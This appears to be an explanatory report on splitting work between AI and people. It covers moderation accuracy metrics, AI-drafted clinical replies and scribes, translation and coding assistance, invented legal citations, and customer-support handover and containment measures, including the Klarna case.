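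TikTok's 93.8% may also measure how much of the work is automated, rather than sensitivity. Social Media Today describes it as the share of violating content that TikTok's automated systems acted on without human review, which would leave out violations that nobody found.

YouTube's figures show why accuracy is a poor measure when violations are rare. If 1.1% of posts broke the rules, an AI that never flagged anything would also be right about 98.9% of the time. It is hard to believe that YouTube's AI finds only 0.15% of violations, so the platform probably used an unusual definition.

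High precision can still leave many mistakes. TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in that half-year. If automation removed 93.8% of them and 2.4% of those removals were wrong, it wrongly removed about 2.5 million pieces.

### How much of the moderation is automated

The share of automated decisions is uncertain too. Besides the summary reports, the law makes platforms submit a record of each moderation decision to a public database, and Trujillo and colleagues found that the two often don't match. TikTok marks 91% of its decisions in the database as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automated moderation in their reports but mark none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. X records nearly all of its decisions as made without automation and most of them as made on the day the post appeared, a combination the researchers consider implausible.

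Figures from outside the EU reports have similar problems. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* says that TikTok removed 175 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, 87% of them by automation, and reinstated 8.4 million (4.8%). That percentage is twice the error rate implied by TikTok's EU precision, although the worldwide total includes human decisions.

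Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram. This percentage sounds tiny because it is a share of all posts, including the harmless ones Meta left alone. If a platform removes 0.5% of all content and wrongly removes 0.1% of all content, one removal in five is a mistake. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports that Meta counted over 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram for the third quarter of 2025. In the following quarter, a bug briefly more than doubled the number. Errors in an automated system can multiply this quickly because the same fault affects every post the system handles.

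Platforms often also publish the share of removed content that their AI found before any user reported it. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that this figure was 99% for Islamic State and al-Qaeda content on Facebook. The figure leaves out everything the platform never removed, so it doesn't measure sensitivity, though it is easily mistaken for it. A platform that misses half of all violations can still reach 99% if hardly any of its removals start with a user report.

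### What appeals can and can't measure

Since the Digital Services Act took effect, users have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems, and platforms have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission. This doesn't mean that 30% of all moderation decisions are wrong. The people who appeal aren't a random sample, and the result depends on how many of them had a good case. Two imaginary platforms illustrate this, assuming that each decides every appeal correctly:

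| | Platform A | Platform B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 50 | 200 |
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 20 | 40 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 47 | 93 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 30% | 30% |
| Successful appeals as a share of removals | 2% | 4% |

Both platforms reverse 30% of appealed decisions, but B makes four times as many mistakes as A. Dividing successful appeals by all removals doesn't give the true error rate either, because it counts every removal that wasn't appealed as correct. On platform B, this method gives an error rate of 4% when the true rate is 20%.

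Many people never appeal because they don't expect to win, don't understand the rule or can't find the form. The law firm Slaughter and May reports a preliminary finding by the Commission that Meta's systems for reporting illegal content and challenging moderation decisions fall short of the law. If a platform makes appealing harder, it will reverse fewer decisions even if it makes just as many mistakes.

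Appeals outside the platform select even more strongly for determined people. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes that users in the EU brought to this independent body between April 2025 and March 2026. The centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could review the content. The figure was 52% for removed content, 63% for content left up and 35% for suspended accounts, though the centre reviewed fewer than 150 suspensions.

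Those were only 28% of its decisions. In the other 72%, the platform didn't supply the content, and the center ruled in the user's favor by default. Counting these default decisions would raise the rate of decisions against platforms from 59% to 88%, but a default decision isn't evidence that the platform was wrong.

Appeals are more useful for finding problems than for counting errors. A sudden rise in successful appeals in one language may reveal a bug or a misunderstood phrase within hours. To estimate the error rate, a platform should have people label a random sample of its decisions. Meta does this to calculate its precision figures. It sometimes has two people label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements.

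### Civil liberties and the people who review

York and McSherry argue that automated mistakes fall most heavily on people who already have little power. According to leaked Meta documents they cite, algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". If this means that 77% of the Arabic posts they deleted were harmless, the algorithms' precision was 23%. Even an AI that isn't especially bad can have precision this low, because very few Arabic posts are terrorist content. But such low precision is a strong reason not to let the AI delete posts without human review.

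The problem is harder in languages with little training data. York and McSherry point to research on Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili in which labelled datasets contained errors, partly because companies had hired too few annotators who spoke the languages. An AI trained on those labels will learn the errors, and a test that uses similar labels won't reveal them.

York and McSherry want AI to flag and prioritize posts while people interpret context and decide appeals. They also want companies to audit their systems regularly for bias, with particular attention to such languages. In 2020, when the pandemic emptied moderation offices, the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked platforms to treat their increased use of automation as temporary, but York and McSherry now accept that it is permanent.

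Meta replies that the newer models work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and can adapt quickly to slang and code words. But a model can process a language without judging content in it well, so the critics need error rates for each language. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages. Those figures don't cover Arabic or Kiswahili, which aren't official EU languages.

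The platforms have a stronger argument for automation when it concerns reviewers' welfare. Meta wants AI to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, and York and McSherry agree that the main benefit of automation is sparing people this work. They describe moderators who look at horrific material, often for low pay, with devastating effects on their mental health.

Flagging makes this exposure worse by concentrating violations. In the example, 2% of all posts break the rules but 15.5% of flagged ones do, so a reviewer who reads only flagged posts sees almost eight times as many violations per hour as one who reads random posts. When the platform automatically removes the 100 highest-scoring posts, reviewers see 85 violations instead of 180. Blurring images or showing them in black and white could reduce the harm from the remaining violations.

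Automation also moves some of the harm to the workers who train the AI. York and McSherry note that these workers look at similar material. RMIT, an Australian university, adds in *The Repost* that many of the people who helped train these systems, and were often harmed by the work, now look set to lose their jobs. A platform can't completely prevent people from seeing graphic content, because somebody has to label the audit samples and decide the appeals. But it can keep the samples small and give the people who check them more time, better pay and psychological support.

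## Having AI draft and people edit

Many jobs involve writing text, and AI can write a first draft for a person to correct. The main example here is replying to messages that patients send their doctors through online portals, which most US health systems offer. Several hospitals have measured how long replying takes when AI drafts the answers.

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical set-up, built into Epic's patient records software. One language model sorts each message into a category, such as test results or medications. Another, GPT-4, drafts a reply from the message, some of the patient's data and the last clinic note. The clinician sees the message and the draft together and chooses "start with draft" or "start blank reply".

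### Checking instead of writing

Doctors who answer a patient's message unaided first work out what the patient needs and then write the reply. If they start from an AI draft, they can skip the first step, because the draft already contains an answer and usually reads well.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) includes an example from San Diego. A patient's knee pain had improved, but an elbow hurt. The AI draft mentioned a possible X-ray or physical therapy. The doctor kept the sentence about the knee and rewrote the rest, explaining that an X-ray probably wouldn't show much without a recent injury and that an examination should come first. This doctor clearly had their own view, but a more tired doctor might have sent the draft, which was polite and not obviously wrong.

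Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. A doctor editing an AI draft can check a wrong dose against the patient's record, but if the draft leaves out a question it should have asked, there is no text to check. The doctor notices the omission only by thinking about what they would have written themselves, which is the work the draft was supposed to save.

AI drafts tend to leave out questions. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated that clinicians ask about symptoms in 36% of replies. Small language models without special instructions did so in 2% of drafts. The models gave a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of replies for clinicians, so they often explained and advised where a clinician would have asked. A prompt that described the elements of a good reply raised the share of drafts with symptom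 questions to 26%.

The researchers also compared drafts with replies that clinicians had written independently. Only 20% of a draft by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model they tested, matched the clinician's reply, and the draft covered only 43% of what the clinician wanted to say. They estimate that such a draft would save about 26% of the editing, compared with 24% if another clinician's reply were used as the draft. Much of the mismatch therefore comes from differences between clinicians, so a better model can't remove it without learning how each one writes.

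But nobody edited a draft in this study. A clinician who sees an acceptable draft may leave in things they would never have written, so the real number of edits is probably lower. Leaving them in saves time when the draft merely differs from what the clinician would have written, but does harm when it omits an important question. There is some evidence that drafts influence what doctors say. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a simulation in which cancer doctors' replies became more alike when they had AI drafts. About 7% of the drafts in that simulation carried a risk of severe harm or death if sent unedited.

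### What the hospitals timed

In San Diego, 52 doctors who volunteered began receiving AI-drafted replies to patient messages on randomly assigned dates, while another 70 worked without them. At Stanford, Garcia and colleagues compared 162 clinicians before and after the drafts were introduced. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 clinicians in Groningen, in the Netherlands. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the logs of 75 health workers in New York.

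| Place | Use of drafts | Time | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Diego | Not reported | Reading 21.8% longer, no significant change in writing | Random start dates, plus doctors without drafts |
| Stanford | 20% of available drafts | No significant change | Before and after |
| Groningen | 58% of replies started from a draft, 25% kept much of it | 153 seconds if much of the draft survived, 157 for a blank reply | Clinicians chose for each message |
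| New York | 19.4% of drafts shown | 331 seconds with a draft, 355 without | Clinicians chose for each message |

The San Diego study has the strongest design, and in it the time doctors saved writing roughly cancelled out the extra time they spent reading. Before they had AI drafts, doctors in the group that started first took a median of 26 seconds to read a message and 70 seconds to reply. With the drafts, reading time rose 21.8%, or about 6 seconds, and writing time fell 5.9%, or about 4 seconds, though that fall could be due to chance. Replies also became 17.9% longer, which patients may appreciate but which doesn't save doctors time.

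The New York result looks better, but clinicians probably chose the drafts that needed little work, and those may have answered easier messages. The figures also leave out much of the time spent reading drafts. If using a draft saves 24 seconds and clinicians use one in five, spending about 6 seconds on each unused draft cancels the saving. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports the researchers' estimate that reading both the message and the draft takes 135% longer than reading the message alone. The software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that nobody answered.

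These hospitals used models from 2023 and 2024. Current models should produce more usable drafts, but clinicians will spend less time reading them only if they read less carefully.

Many clinicians like the drafts anyway. At Stanford, clinicians' average task load score fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and their work exhaustion score fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 4. Those are large changes for a tool that clinicians used in one reply out of five. Only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed both surveys, and there was no control group, so enthusiasm for a new tool may explain part of the improvement. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that starting from a draft also takes less mental effort than starting from a blank page. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that time savings were inconsistent but many clinicians felt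 less burdened.

### Drafts with planted errors

People who feel less burdened may also check less. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) identifies these errors as false statements or potentially harmful omissions. Between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to correct them adequately, and the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

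If those ranges apply to each error, 7 to 9 doctors sent the faulty draft unedited, leaving 4 to 8 who edited it without fixing the error. A hospital that counts edited drafts as checked would wrongly count all of those 4 to 8 drafts.

The study is small, and because every doctor had AI drafts, it can't show how many mistakes the same doctors would have made writing alone. Busy doctors also forget questions when they write without AI. But they wouldn't normally invent a false statement about a patient's record, and in this study some false statements in the drafts got through because of automation bias (accepting a machine's answer without enough checking).

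### Notes on clinic visits

AI scribes record a doctor's conversation with a patient and draft the note for the patient's chart. The evidence for them is better than for message drafts and includes two randomized trials published in 2025.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) assigned 238 doctors to use one of two AI scribes or work as usual for two months. Doctors with the scribe Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group. Those with Microsoft's DAX Copilot spent 1.7% less, a difference that could be due to chance. But doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If it didn't affect the other visits, it cut the time per note by about a third in the visits where they used it.

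In the other trial, run by researchers in Wisconsin, clinicians got an AI scribe at different, randomly chosen times. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that they spent about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) less per day on documentation and felt less exhausted. Their professional fulfillment also rose, but that increase could be due to chance. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, state that the software company did not fund the trial.

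A larger study without random assignment found a similar time saving. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* cites a comparison of 8,581 clinicians, 1,809 of whom adopted AI scribes. Adopters spent 16 minutes less on documentation per eight scheduled hours, but only 13.4 minutes less in the records software overall, so they may have spent some of the saved time on other tasks in the software. One of the researchers, Rebecca Mishuris, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* that savings this modest probably don't fully explain the drop in burnout that earlier studies found.

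The average effect on documentation time is still uncertain. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* pooled the studies that measured it and found a range that includes both a large saving and a moderate increase.

Scribes probably save more time than message drafts because the doctor can check a note against memory of the conversation and the decisions already made, whereas a reply to a new message requires a new decision. But memory is imperfect, and it fades by the evening, when many doctors finish their notes. Scribes can leave out details, attribute a statement to the wrong person or invent content, and the doctors in Lukac and colleagues' trial reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally".

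### Translators and programmers

Professional translators have corrected machine drafts, which they call post-editing, for much longer than doctors have. Plitt and Masselot timed 12 translators on texts from the software company Autodesk (*A Productivity Test of Statistical Machine Translation Post-Editing in a Typical Localisation Context*, 2010). The translators completed 74% more words per hour with machine drafts, and reviewers found fewer errors in the edited translations. Green, Heer and Manning also found that post-editing saved time and improved quality (*The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, 2013).

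A drawback of having people edit AI drafts is that the resulting texts are more alike. In *Post-editese* (2019), Toral found that post-edited machine translations have simpler, more uniform wording than translations written from scratch, and stay closer to the structure of the original language. This uniformity is useful in a software manual but undesirable in a novel.

Translators can compare a machine draft with the original text sentence by sentence, so they can see if the machine skipped one. Doctors editing a drafted reply to a patient have no original to compare it with, which may be why they gain less from drafts than translators do.

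Programmers can run AI-written code and test it, but tests find only the faults that somebody thought to test for. In 2025 the research group METR published a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, so they read many that they didn't use. In a February 2026 follow-up, METR found signs of a speed-up with newer tools but couldn't reliably measure its size, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

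Faster writing also moves work to reviewers. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reported in 2025 that teams with heavy AI use merged 98% more code changes and spent 91% more time on review. In December 2025, CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, found about 1.7 times as many problems in AI-assisted changes as in human ones. Both companies profit from concern about review, and neither assigned AI use at random. But a team with the same number of reviewers will miss more problems if it has nearly twice as many changes to review and each change contains more problems.

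### Signing without opening the sources

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a lawyer used ChatGPT to research a court filing, and the chatbot invented several court decisions. When he asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT replied that it was. A colleague read the filing for flow and grammar and signed it. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, and the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

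Two lawyers reviewed the filing, but the review failed because neither looked up each decision in a legal database. The first checked the AI's answer with the same AI, and the second checked the prose, where errors were least likely.

Deloitte made a similar mistake in a report on an automated system that penalizes welfare recipients, which cost the Australian government about A$440,000. In 2025, Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model, and agreed to refund part of the fee. Evidently nobody at Deloitte or the department that accepted the report had looked up the references before publication. Rudge found the problem because he knew the field and recognized that a colleague hadn't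 written the book the report attributed to her.

A false citation looks exactly like a real one, so an editor can't catch it by reading the draft carefully. The person who signs the document has to open the source, and any estimate of the time saved by having AI write the draft should account for this checking.

### When a draft saves time

Let *w* be the time it takes to write a reply from scratch, *r* the extra time to read and check a draft, *e* the time to correct a usable draft, and *u* the share of drafts that are usable. The clinician checks every draft, corrects the usable ones and writes the other replies from scratch:

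time with drafts = r + u × e + (1 − u) × w

Drafting saves time if this is less than *w*, which means:

u > r / (w − e)

Suppose a person takes 90 seconds to write a message, 20 to check an AI draft and 30 to correct a usable one. If they write the message from scratch whenever the draft is unusable, AI drafting saves time only when more than a third of the drafts are usable. If half are usable, it saves an average of 10 seconds per message.

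In the Groningen figures, when clinicians used much of an AI draft, they took a median of 19 seconds longer to begin their reply, then finished it only 14 seconds faster than when they started from a blank one. By those medians, drafting wouldn't save time even if every draft were usable. But medians don't add up exactly, and the measured total time was 4 seconds shorter with drafts, a difference that could be due to chance.

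Errors that are hard to spot add another cost. Let *m* be the share of messages that go out with an error the clinician wouldn't have made alone, and *c* the time it takes to put one right:

saving per message = u × (w − e) − r − m × c

Suppose 1% of all messages get a draft that looks usable but contains a serious error, clinicians miss two-thirds of these errors, and each missed error takes 20 minutes of phone calls and corrections to fix. Fixing the missed errors would then add an average of 8 seconds per message.

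| Situation | Checking time | Usable drafts | Saving per message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No hidden errors | 20 seconds | 50% | 10 seconds |
| Hidden errors in 1% of messages | 20 seconds | 50% | 2 seconds |
| Hidden errors in 2% of messages | 20 seconds | 50% | 6 seconds lost |
| Careful checking that catches them all | 35 seconds | 50% | 5 seconds lost |
| Careful checking, drafts only where they tend to work | 35 seconds | 80% | 13 seconds |

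A rise in hidden errors from 1% to 2% turns the saving into a loss. Checking more carefully doesn't restore the saving, because clinicians can't tell which drafts contain errors, so they have to spend the extra 15 seconds on all of them. The calculation also counts only the clinician's time. If an error can injure a patient, the hospital should check carefully even where that makes editing AI drafts slower than writing from scratch.

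### Making drafts easier to check

A draft is faster to check when the source appears beside each claim. If a draft says a patient's iron level is normal, a link to the lab result lets the doctor confirm it in a few seconds. The link has to open the actual record, because an AI that invents a claim can also invent a reference for it.

Links don't help with omissions. For those, Seegmiller and colleagues propose replacing some drafted text with prompts. For example, the software might remind the clinician to ask about symptoms but leave the wording to them. This saves less typing but keeps the clinician thinking about what to ask.

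The software can also mark doubtful passages. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, had a language model check drafts for 59 kinds of error. When the model was also given up to five similar past messages with the clinicians' replies, it found 58% of the errors a physician had identified, compared with 29% without those examples. But only 44% of the errors it reported were on the physician's list. Marks of this quality can direct attention to a problem, but a clinician who reads only the marked passages will miss many errors.

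The simplest measure is to write no draft for some types of message. The New York researchers suggest drafting only where a draft is likely to help, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. Messages that need no reply are easy to exclude. Messages about new symptoms are also good candidates for exclusion, because the right answer often starts with a question. A hospital can find others in its usage logs. In Groningen, neurologists started from the draft in 95% of their replies and gastroenterologists in 30%, although all departments used the same prompts. Clicking on a draft doesn't prove that it was usable, so a hospital should also check how much of the draft's text remains in the reply, and switch drafting off for any message type where the usable share stays below the break-even point.

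## Splitting customer support between AI and human agents

Companies divide customer support between AI and human agents in two main ways. In one, the AI suggests replies to a human agent, who talks to the customer. This is a form of drafting and editing, but the agent has to work quickly because a customer is waiting, and often several are at once. In the other, the AI talks to the customer and hands over what it can't resolve to a human agent. This is a form of routing, and customers get the AI's answers without anyone having checked them.

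### When AI suggests the replies

The best-known study of the first design is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025). It covers 5,172 agents who gave technical support by chat for a large company that sells software to small US businesses. The AI tool, built on GPT-3, suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documentation. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet.

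*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer and larger experiment at the online retailer Alibaba. In early 2024 the company randomly gave 2,895 of 5,940 agents an AI assistant for four weeks. At the start of each chat, the assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it.

| | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Ni and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
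| Typical chat without AI | About 40 minutes, mostly diagnosis | About 8 minutes, with standard solutions |
| Length of chats | 8.5% shorter | 1.1% shorter |
| Customers' opinion | No real change | Ratings up 0.04 on a five-point scale |
| Problems solved | 1.3 percentage points more, which could be chance | No change in repeat contacts |
| Weakest agents | 30% more issues resolved per hour | Ratings up 0.81 points |
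| Strongest agents | Slightly faster, slightly lower quality | Ratings down 0.28 points |

At the software company, agents with AI resolved 15% more issues per hour, up from about 2.0 to 2.3. Shorter chats account for an increase of about 9%, and most of the rest came from agents handling more chats at once.

Novices gained much more than experts. Agents with two months' experience who used the AI did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The developers had given extra weight to the best agents' chats when they trained the tool, so it probably taught novices what experts already knew. Agents retained some of what they learned. During outages, those who had used the AI still worked faster than they had before they started using it. The gains were largest for moderately rare problems. Agents already knew how to solve the common ones, and the AI had too few examples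 of the rarest.

Managers chose who got the tool first, so they could have favored stronger agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this by using the date when each agent's team first got access, and found nearly the same effects on chat length and chats per hour. A bigger limitation is that the tool predates ChatGPT, so the 15% isn't an estimate of what current AI could do.

Alibaba's assistant was newer but saved much less time. Agents used its suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Identifying the problem took an average of 36 seconds out of nearly eight minutes, so even doing it instantly would have shortened chats by only about 8%. The assistant couldn't help much with solving problems either, because the rules on what agents could offer customers stayed the same.

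The most surprising result is that the top fifth of agents got lower ratings when they had the AI, and slightly more of their customers came back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted these agents' routines, because those who used it spent longer in other chats before returning to a waiting customer. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the fall in ratings, since switching between chats was not randomly assigned. All the agents had been in the job for less than a year, so even the top fifth were not veterans.

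A company can give the tool to new agents first and let its best agents turn it off. The company may also need the best agents' own answers to train the next version. At the software company, the best agents followed the tool's suggestions more and more over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats.

Newer tools can also carry out steps in a company's software. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) describes advisers who used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue a discount code and now type a prompt. This probably saves more time than suggesting a sentence for the adviser to use. But handling time doesn't measure whether the customer got the right code or whether a discount solved the problem.

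### How a conversation passes from AI to a person

Suppose a customer's kettle breaks two weeks after the return period has ended. If the AI talks to customers first, the conversation might go like this:

1. The AI confirms who the customer is, finds the order and asks what is wrong.
2. It looks for a solution among the actions the company allows it to take, such as sending a replacement within the return period.
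3. None of them fits, or another trigger for a handover occurs.
4. The software puts the customer in the queue for the right team and shows the expected wait.
5. An agent receives the conversation, the order and a summary of what the AI has tried.
6. The agent tells the customer in a sentence what they understand the problem to be, so that the customer can correct it, and takes over.

Alibaba's process is similar. Its chatbot retrieves the customer's orders and suggests solutions from a fixed list. If none of them works, the customer can switch to a human agent in the same chat window. The agent sees the customer's contact details, orders and earlier interactions. Alibaba uses both designs, since after the chatbot handed customers over, the AI assistant in the experiment helped the agents serve them.

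Companies usually need several triggers, because each one misses some of the conversations that need a person.

| Trigger | Example | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The customer asks for a person | The customer types "agent" | Some customers leave before they find out how to ask |
| Topic | Fraud, a death in the family, a legal threat | The AI may misread the topic |
| Low confidence | The AI gives its best answer a low score | The AI can be confident and wrong |
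| Repeated failure | The customer asks the same question a third time | The customer is already annoyed |
| Money at stake | A refund of more than $200 | A small refund can still involve a serious complaint |

A confident wrong answer may not set off any of these triggers if the customer believes it, as when Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about fares. A money limit is safer if the payment software enforces it, because an AI that is only told not to exceed the limit may still do so.

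A human agent taking over from the AI needs to know who the customer is, whether they have passed the identity check, what they want, what the AI has tried and what it has promised. Promises are easy to leave out of a summary, but an agent who doesn't know the AI offered a refund may refuse one. Customers have to repeat anything that doesn't transfer, which often includes the identity check if chat and telephone run on separate systems. If 5,000 customers a week each spend two minutes repeating themselves, the agents lose about 167 hours a week.

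Some repetition is useful because the AI's summary may be wrong. If the AI reports that a customer wants a refund when they want a new kettle, an agent who trusts the summary will start solving the wrong problem. Agents therefore need the full conversation as well as the summary.

In a Gartner survey of 3,566 customers in February and March 2026, 87% said it was essential for companies that use generative AI to offer a way to reach a person (Davison, 2026, *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human*). Half said that generative AI makes their dealings with companies easier, so many customers must find it helpful and still want access to a person. A company can't use the 87% figure to work out how many agents it needs, because customers may rarely use an option they consider essential.

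When the survey also asked customers who were unwilling to use AI what might change their minds, the most common answer was the ability to switch to a person. An easy handover may therefore lead more customers to try the AI, even though it also makes the AI easier to leave. Eric Keller, a Gartner analyst, advises companies not to make AI a required first step for every issue, because customers forced through several failed attempts are less likely to use it again. He suggests that the AI collect information but try to solve the problem only when its confidence is high.

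### Containment and resolution

Many companies judge their support AI by containment, the share of conversations that end without reaching a person. Containment differs from resolution, the share of customers whose problem was solved by either the AI or a person. A customer who gives up while talking to the AI counts as contained but not resolved.

Suppose a company has 10,000 conversations a week. To reduce the load on its agents, it makes customers try the AI three more times before they can ask for a person.

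| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ended without a person | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| Solved by the AI | 4,250 (85% of those) | 4,900 (70% of those) |
| Handed to a person | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Solved by a person | 4,500 (90% of those) | 2,700 (90% of those) |
| Containment | 50% | 70% |
| Resolution | 87.5% | 76% |

The number of unsolved problems nearly doubles, from 1,250 to 2,400, even though the 20-percentage-point rise in containment looks like a great success. The AI keeps 2,000 more customers but solves only 650 more problems, while human agents would have solved 1,800 of those customers' problems.

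If a conversation with a human agent costs $5, the change saves $10,000 a week but leaves 1,150 more problems unsolved. It is worth making only if each unsolved problem costs the company less than about $8.70. One more conversation with a human agent would account for $5 of that, and any lost customers would add to the cost.

Repeat contacts can inflate the containment rate even further. A customer who tries the AI three times and then gives up counts as three contained conversations. The company should therefore link all of a customer's contacts about the same issue and count them as one problem.

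Resolution is harder to measure. Alibaba counts a chat as unresolved if the customer comes back with the same issue within three days, which happened after 38% of chats in the experiment. Ratings are a less reliable measure of resolution because customers rated only about 15% of chats, and the AI assistant raised the average rating without reducing repeat contacts.

Counting repeat contacts misses customers who gave up or found help elsewhere. In the Gartner survey, customers were about three times as likely to have used an outside tool such as ChatGPT in their latest service interaction as a company's own chatbot. Some customers who never come back may have solved their problem that way, and the company would wrongly credit its own AI. A better check is to audit a sample of contained conversations and find out what happened next, such as whether the refund arrived. When the company's records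 don't show the outcome, someone has to ask the customer.

The industry seems to be moving in this direction. Veiga (2026), in *Customer service shifts toward agentic AI*, reports from an industry event that support teams now focus less on call speed and deflection (keeping customers away from human agents) and more on solving problems.

### The questions left for people

Once AI handles the easy questions, agents spend more time on each conversation and make mistakes in a larger share of them, even if they work exactly as well as before. Suppose a company gets 6,000 easy questions and 4,000 hard ones. Agents spend 4 minutes on each easy question and get 2% of them wrong. They spend 14 minutes on each hard question and get 10% of them wrong. The company then adds an AI that handles 5,000 of the easy questions and 1,000 of the hard ones. The AI gets 5% of its easy questions and 20% of its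 hard ones wrong.

| | People, before | People, after | AI, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy questions | 6,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Hard questions | 4,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Average human time | 8 minutes | 11.5 minutes | – |
| Wrong answers | 520 | 320 | 450 |
| Error rate | 5.2% | 8% | 7.5% |

The average human time changes only because the mix does:

before: (6,000 × 4 + 4,000 × 14) / 10,000 = 8 minutes

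after: (1,000 × 4 + 3,000 × 14) / 4,000 = 11.5 minutes

The AI is at least twice as likely as an agent to get either kind of question wrong, and wrong answers across the whole company rise from 520 to 770. Yet the AI's average error rate is slightly lower than the agents', at 7.5% against 8%, because most of its questions are easy. A manager who looked only at the averages would wrongly conclude that the AI was more accurate than the agents, and that the agents had become 44% slower and much less careful.

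Staffing plans can go wrong for the same reason. The AI takes 60% of the questions, but the hours of human work fall by only 42.5%, from about 1,333 to 767. A company that cut its staff by 60% would have 533 hours available for 767 hours of work, and customers would wait longer for an agent.

Targets need to change too. Managers at the software company in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay, and some bonus targets were for chats per hour or the share of chats resolved. In the example, an agent handling one chat at a time goes from 7.5 chats an hour to 5.2. If the company doesn't adjust the target, agents lose pay because their work has become harder.

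To compare agents fairly, the company can look at each type of question separately. It can also recalculate the averages using the old mix of questions. Here that gives 8 minutes and 5.2% again, which shows that the agents' performance hasn't changed. In practice the correction will be incomplete, because the AI tends to hand over the hardest questions of every type, so a password reset that reaches a person is probably an unusual one.

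Agents' work can also get worse. They talk to more customers who are already annoyed with the AI, and they lose the easy conversations that gave them a rest. New agents have fewer simple questions to learn from. Suggested replies might make up for some of this, since they help novices most, but neither the Alibaba experiment nor the earlier study tested that.

### Companies that moved work back to people

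Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer service chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total. It also stopped hiring for more than a year. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had put too much weight on cost, which led to "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* quotes his promise that there would "be always a human if you want". Klarna began testing a new group of agents who log in remotely when they want to work, and hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand agents it used through outside contractors.

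Klarna's AI assistant was still handling two-thirds of inquiries that same month, a company spokesperson told the trade publication CX Dive. By November, it was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, according to Siemiatkowski (CX Dive, 2025). The reversal mainly concerned the remaining third of inquiries and how easily customers could reach a person.

Klarna says that customers are as satisfied with the AI as with human agents, and that repeat issues have fallen by 25% since the launch. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers complained that the AI gave generic answers and couldn't handle more complicated questions. Both accounts can be true if the AI mostly gets simple questions. But then equal satisfaction doesn't show that the AI is as good as a person, because the agents' ratings come from harder conversations.

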